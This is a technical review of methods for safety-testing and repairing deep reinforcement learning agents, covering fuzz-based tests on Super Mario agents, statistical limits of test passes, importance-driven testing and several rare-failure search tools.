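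The authors compared repair with simply training for longer. They took an ordinary agent trained for 15,000 episodes and either repaired it twice or trained it for another 15,000 episodes. Both options used the same number of episodes, including the fuzzing runs. They ran each option only five times because of the computing time required. According to *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing* (2024), which describes the published code and data, a single Mario experiment takes between 12 hours and 3 days.

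On level 3, the original agent played badly, and longer training improved neither its reward nor its safety. After one round of repair, the agents failed almost none of the safety tests, but their rewards were still low. They were now dying at a point in the level that no test reached. For a second round, Tappler and colleagues added fuzz-trace examples from around that point, gave the demonstrations ten times as much weight in the training objective, and retrained for longer on stored examples. The resulting agents collected more reward than those trained with demonstrations from the start and still passed nearly all the tests.

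This is a good result for repair, but it is partly due to Aichernig and coauthors' diagnosis. They found the remaining weakness by looking at how long the agents survived, not from the safety tests, and then changed the settings to address it. They made no comparable change for the agents that trained for longer.

On level 4, the original agent already collected high rewards, so only its safety needed to improve. Longer training could make safety worse. The first round of repair also made it worse, because it fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere. The second round removed most of these, although one of the 16 tests still failed in three of the five runs.

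Aichernig and coauthors also repaired an agent in a gridworld with three rooms and squares of lava. They report that the proportion of 5,000 tests it failed was 0.16 before repair and 0.0062 on average afterwards. The first figure is probably a misprint, since the axis of the accompanying chart ends at 0.03. A value of 0.016 would fit the chart and would mean that repair prevented about 60% of the failures, not 96%. Either way, they found the reduction statistically significant, while longer training brought no improvement. The repaired agent also kept away from squares where one wrong move would be fatal, and reached the goal in fewer steps.

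The tests that measured these repairs start from states on the reference trace, and the fuzz traces used for repair descend from that same trace, so repair trains the agent close to where it is tested. A stronger check would be a fresh search for failures, which He and colleagues ran after retraining their agents on the runs in which the challenger had won. In the hopping task, the retrained agent failed 74% less often in the situations where it had failed before, but a new two-hour search still found 106 failures, only about 31% fewer than the original search. In MountainCar, the agent no longer failed in any of the old situations, but the new search found 37 others in which it did.

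## What the safety tests found and what they show about a policy

On the first Mario level, every test suite found safety violations in every agent, even after 80,000 episodes of training. Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times for 40 steps. With the simple suite, in which the agent takes control exactly at the boundary states, the *right-complex* agent lost a life in about 38% of runs. The *2-moves* agent was the safest and failed in about 10%.

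The results behind these averages differ greatly between boundary states. The *right-complex* agent failed least often at the early states, which it had explored most during training. The interval suite, which also hands over control slightly earlier or later, found failures at boundary states 3 and 4 that the simple suite had missed.

This is a reason to test around a boundary state as well as on it, but chance may have played a part. The interval suite contains every simple test, so it gave the agent ten more runs to fail from the same position, and Aichernig and coauthors don't report which of the interval tests failed. They describe the opposite result in another experiment, where the simple suite found a failure at boundary state 11 but a larger suite that included the same test did not.

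The comparison between agents needs even more caution because, like the performance results, it rests on a single training run per configuration. Repeating the tests doesn't show how much a score would change if the agent were retrained.

### A harder level and a different reward

The agents did considerably worse on the second level. The *2-moves* agent was again the safest, but it failed in nearly every run at several boundary states. Aichernig and coauthors suggest that the results were worse because the level has more boundary states. More boundary states would explain more deaths per level, but they would not by themselves raise the fail frequency, which is an average over tests. The situations must also have been harder, or the agents less prepared for them.

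Training with sparse rewards mostly made the agents less safe. After 20,000 episodes, agents trained this way failed more often than agents with normal rewards in every comparison except one, the *right-complex* agent on the simple suite. Aichernig and coauthors suggest that the sparse-reward agents may have learned less well.

There was one improvement, at boundary state 12, where the *right-complex* agent with sparse rewards behaved safely and its counterpart with normal rewards had failed. But the counterpart had trained for 80,000 episodes and the sparse-reward agents for at most 40,000, so the reward was not the only difference.

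### Does a high reward mean a safe agent?

If average reward showed how safe an agent is, a tester could look at the scores and skip the safety tests. Tappler and colleagues calculated the correlation between fail frequency and average reward over all agents, stages of training and test suites. The coefficient was −0.7, so agents with higher rewards tended to fail less. A straight-line relationship accounts for about half of the variation in fail frequency (0.7² = 0.49). It is unclear which agents the coefficient covers, since they mention four stages of training when reporting it but list only three elsewhere.

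Part of the correlation also comes from how the rewards were measured. Aichernig and coauthors measured them during the safety tests, where an agent that dies loses 25 points and its run ends, so an agent that dies often will almost inevitably score less.

Among the agents trained for 20,000 episodes, the *basic* agent was the safest but had the lowest reward, possibly because it can walk slowly and turn back. A test only requires the agent to stay alive for 40 steps, so an agent can pass by lingering in front of a pit. After 80,000 episodes, the *2-moves* agent was both the safest and the best rewarded, as it was on the second level. Aichernig and coauthors suspect that the penalty for dying was too small to make the *right-complex* agent behave safely.

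Reward and safety can also conflict because of how the reward is defined. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish functional faults, where the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, where it earns too little reward. In their example, a driverless car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner, so it earns more reward than a safe car if the reward depends on arrival time.

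### What a failure shows

When an agent fails a simple or interval test, it has lost a life from a position where survival was possible. The reference trace passed through the same position and went on to finish the level. This is an advantage over starting the agent in arbitrary positions, some of which may be impossible to survive. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Lin, Meng and Zheng, also counts a test as valid only if some sequence of actions passes it. The action-coverage tests in Aichernig and coauthors' paper don't always meet this standard.

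When outcomes depend on chance, the reference trace is weaker evidence because it may have succeeded by luck. Suppose that even the best possible policy dies in 30% of runs from some state. An agent that fails there in 38% of runs is close to optimal, but it gets the same score as an agent that fails in 38% of runs from a state where a better policy would never die.

The fail frequency also differs from the risk in ordinary play, because the safety tests measure how often an agent fails from a boundary state but not how often it reaches that state. If an agent reaches a boundary state in only 1% of its episodes and then fails 38% of the time, that state adds 0.38 percentage points to its overall failure rate (0.01 × 0.38 = 0.0038).

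Small risks can also add up. An agent with a 10% chance of dying at each of twelve boundary states in a row would survive all of them only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

Aichernig and coauthors would object that the 1% shouldn't matter, because they expect a safe agent to cope with any situation. This requirement is sensible if the agent will be used under conditions that differ from its training, since a gust of wind or a different starting position can put it in a state it never used to visit. But an agent can also be safe because it keeps its distance from danger, and the tests don't take that into account. To find the actual risk, a tester could also run ordinary episodes, count how often the agent comes close to each boundary state, and weight the fail frequencies accordingly.

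### What a pass shows

If an agent's true probability of failing a test is *p*, it passes all ten runs with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten passes out of ten are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that fails about one run in four. To lower the upper limit on *p* to 1%, the tester would need 299 runs without a failure.

One suite found a failure at boundary state 11 and another missed it, which is unsurprising with so few runs. An agent that fails 10% of the time passes ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

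This calculation assumes that the runs differ by chance. If the game and the agent were both deterministic, all ten runs would be identical, so one would be enough. But the result would then apply only to that exact situation, and the agent might still fail if it took control one step earlier.

Lin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent may succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. An agent that escapes at the last possible moment may therefore still fail in easier situations, so passing the boundary tests doesn't show that it is safe in the rest of the level, even if the search has found every boundary state.

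### The objections of Zolfagharian and colleagues

All the tests start on or near one route through the level, so an agent that passes every test can still fail at a hazard elsewhere. This is the most important objection that Zolfagharian and colleagues raise. They also claim, mistakenly, that the method needs a stochastic policy. Tappler and colleagues define policies as deterministic, and the Mario agents need randomness only to break ties. The claim would be serious if it were true, since Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that randomised actions are unacceptable in many safety-critical applications.

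Zolfagharian and colleagues' own tool, STARLA, stays closer to what the agent does in practice. It starts with runs of the agent from randomly varied starting conditions. A genetic algorithm then recombines and alters these runs, favouring those with low rewards, a high predicted probability of failure, or actions about which the agent was uncertain. It is therefore harder to object that the agent would never have reached the failures STARLA finds. However, STARLA can't guarantee that an agent is safe either, as Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *SMARLA*, a later paper on monitoring agents while they run.

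### Tests that can prove safety

Tappler and Könighofer, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, have since come to a similar view. In *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024), they, Pranger and Chockler write that tests chosen to provoke failures give no assurance of safety when they pass, because such tests lack a proper notion of coverage. They are writing about such methods in general, but they cite the 2022 paper just before this remark.

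Their alternative, importance-driven testing, starts from an MDP of the environment, a deterministic policy and a required probability of staying safe. It then works as follows:

1. For every state, calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic probability of staying safe. The optimistic one assumes the best action wherever the policy's choice is still unknown, and the pessimistic one assumes the worst.
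2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic probability meets the requirement, and as failing if even its optimistic probability falls short.
3. Rank the states by importance, which is the difference between the optimistic probabilities after the best and the worst action.
4. Look up the policy's actions in the most important states, and delete all other actions there from the model.
5. Repeat until the two probabilities are nearly equal in every state.

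For example, if one action leaves a 90% chance of staying safe and another leaves 20%, the importance of the state is 0.7. In a deterministic environment, every boundary state has an importance of 1, because one action leaves a guaranteed way to stay safe and another leaves none. Importance therefore extends the idea of a boundary state to environments where an action can make failure more likely without making it certain.

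The method needs few tests because it doesn't have to check the policy in states where even the worst choices would be safe. Pranger and colleagues tried it in a gridworld with 196 states, one for each combination of 49 squares and four directions the agent can face. The agent had to avoid lava with certainty, although the squares around the lava were slippery. After checking 33 of the policy's decisions, the method had classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. When the researchers picked states at random, they had to check almost all of them.

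They had trained this policy from one fixed starting position. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, was safe in every state where safety was possible. This partly supports the 2022 paper's premise, since it shows that an agent can learn to cope with situations away from its usual route. It also suggests that varying the starting position may be a simple remedy, though the comparison covered only two policies.

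In a drone navigation task with 25,517 states, Pranger and colleagues separated avoidable from unavoidable safety violations. They tested policies designed for five levels of wind noise and required a 95% chance of avoiding buildings and staying within the permitted area. At the three lower levels, the policies met this requirement in every state where it was possible. At the two highest, they failed in 15 and 775 states where a better policy could have met it.

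Random testing, by contrast, produced an average of 613 failed tests at the second-highest noise level, although the policy was at fault in only 15 states. Failed runs and faulty states are different counts, but the comparison shows how misleading a raw number of failures can be.

The guarantees depend on a correct model of the environment, which the 2022 method was designed to do without. Large models are also a problem. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar states and tested only a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but meant they could miss unsafe behaviour.

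### Learned models and neuron coverage

If no model exists, a tester can try to learn one from recorded runs. Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues did this for four standard control tasks in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023). They grouped similar states into clusters and inferred an MDP from the order in which the runs passed through the clusters. They then calculated a policy from the MDP, ran it in the real environment, and added the new runs to their data to improve the model.

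In the 2024 conference version, they used such models for differential testing, which compares two agents in the same situations, and found significant differences in how often the agents failed. Comparing agents partly solves the problem of unavoidable failures. If one agent reliably survives a situation in which another often dies, the second could have done better. But if both fail, the tester still doesn't know whether any agent could have survived.

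Tappler also used a learned model to choose tests for a Mario agent, this time to examine whether neuron coverage is a useful measure of a test suite. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. A suite that activates more of the network is meant to be more thorough, much as tests of ordinary software should execute most of the code. In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024), Tappler and Lorber found that better-chosen tests detected more failures but did not necessarily achieve high neuron coverage. A tester therefore can't use high coverage as a sign that the agent has faced the situations that matter.

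### Finding and counting rare failures

The Mario agents failed so often that finding failures took little effort, but well-trained agents are harder to test. Lin and colleagues chose agents that failed fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests and measured how many tests it took to find the first failure. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones and prioritizes the starting conditions that a person would expect to be hardest. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, these are the most extreme permitted positions and speeds. The table shows averages over 20 experiments.

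| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random tests to first failure | PRT tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 491.5 | 62.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 532.8 | 70.2 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177.1 | 444.3 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261.3 | 524.9 |

PRT depends on a good guess about where the agent will struggle. In Mountain Car, the guess was slightly wrong, and MDPFuzz, which looks for low rewards, needed only 96 tests. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so MDPFuzz had little to guide its search and needed 2,341 tests, far more than random testing. These figures measure the testing methods rather than the safety of the agents, since an agent that fails on the 63rd well-chosen test may still fail only about twice in a thousand random tests.

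*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on an agent's training records to predict how an episode will unfold, and uses it to choose 50 situations to run in a simulator. Some earlier evaluations relied on failures recorded during training, but an agent may have learned to avoid these by the time training ends. When Xu and colleagues repeated 4,547 recorded parking situations with the final agent, it passed 71 that had been recorded as failures and failed 20 that had been recorded as passes.

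Xu and colleagues also excluded exact repeats of known failures. In a driving task, one version of their search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were repeats. A different search strategy with the same model found 12.2 new failures on average. They ran each situation only once and acknowledge that this makes individual results noisy. With ten runs per situation, as in the Mario tests, 50 runs would have covered only five situations.
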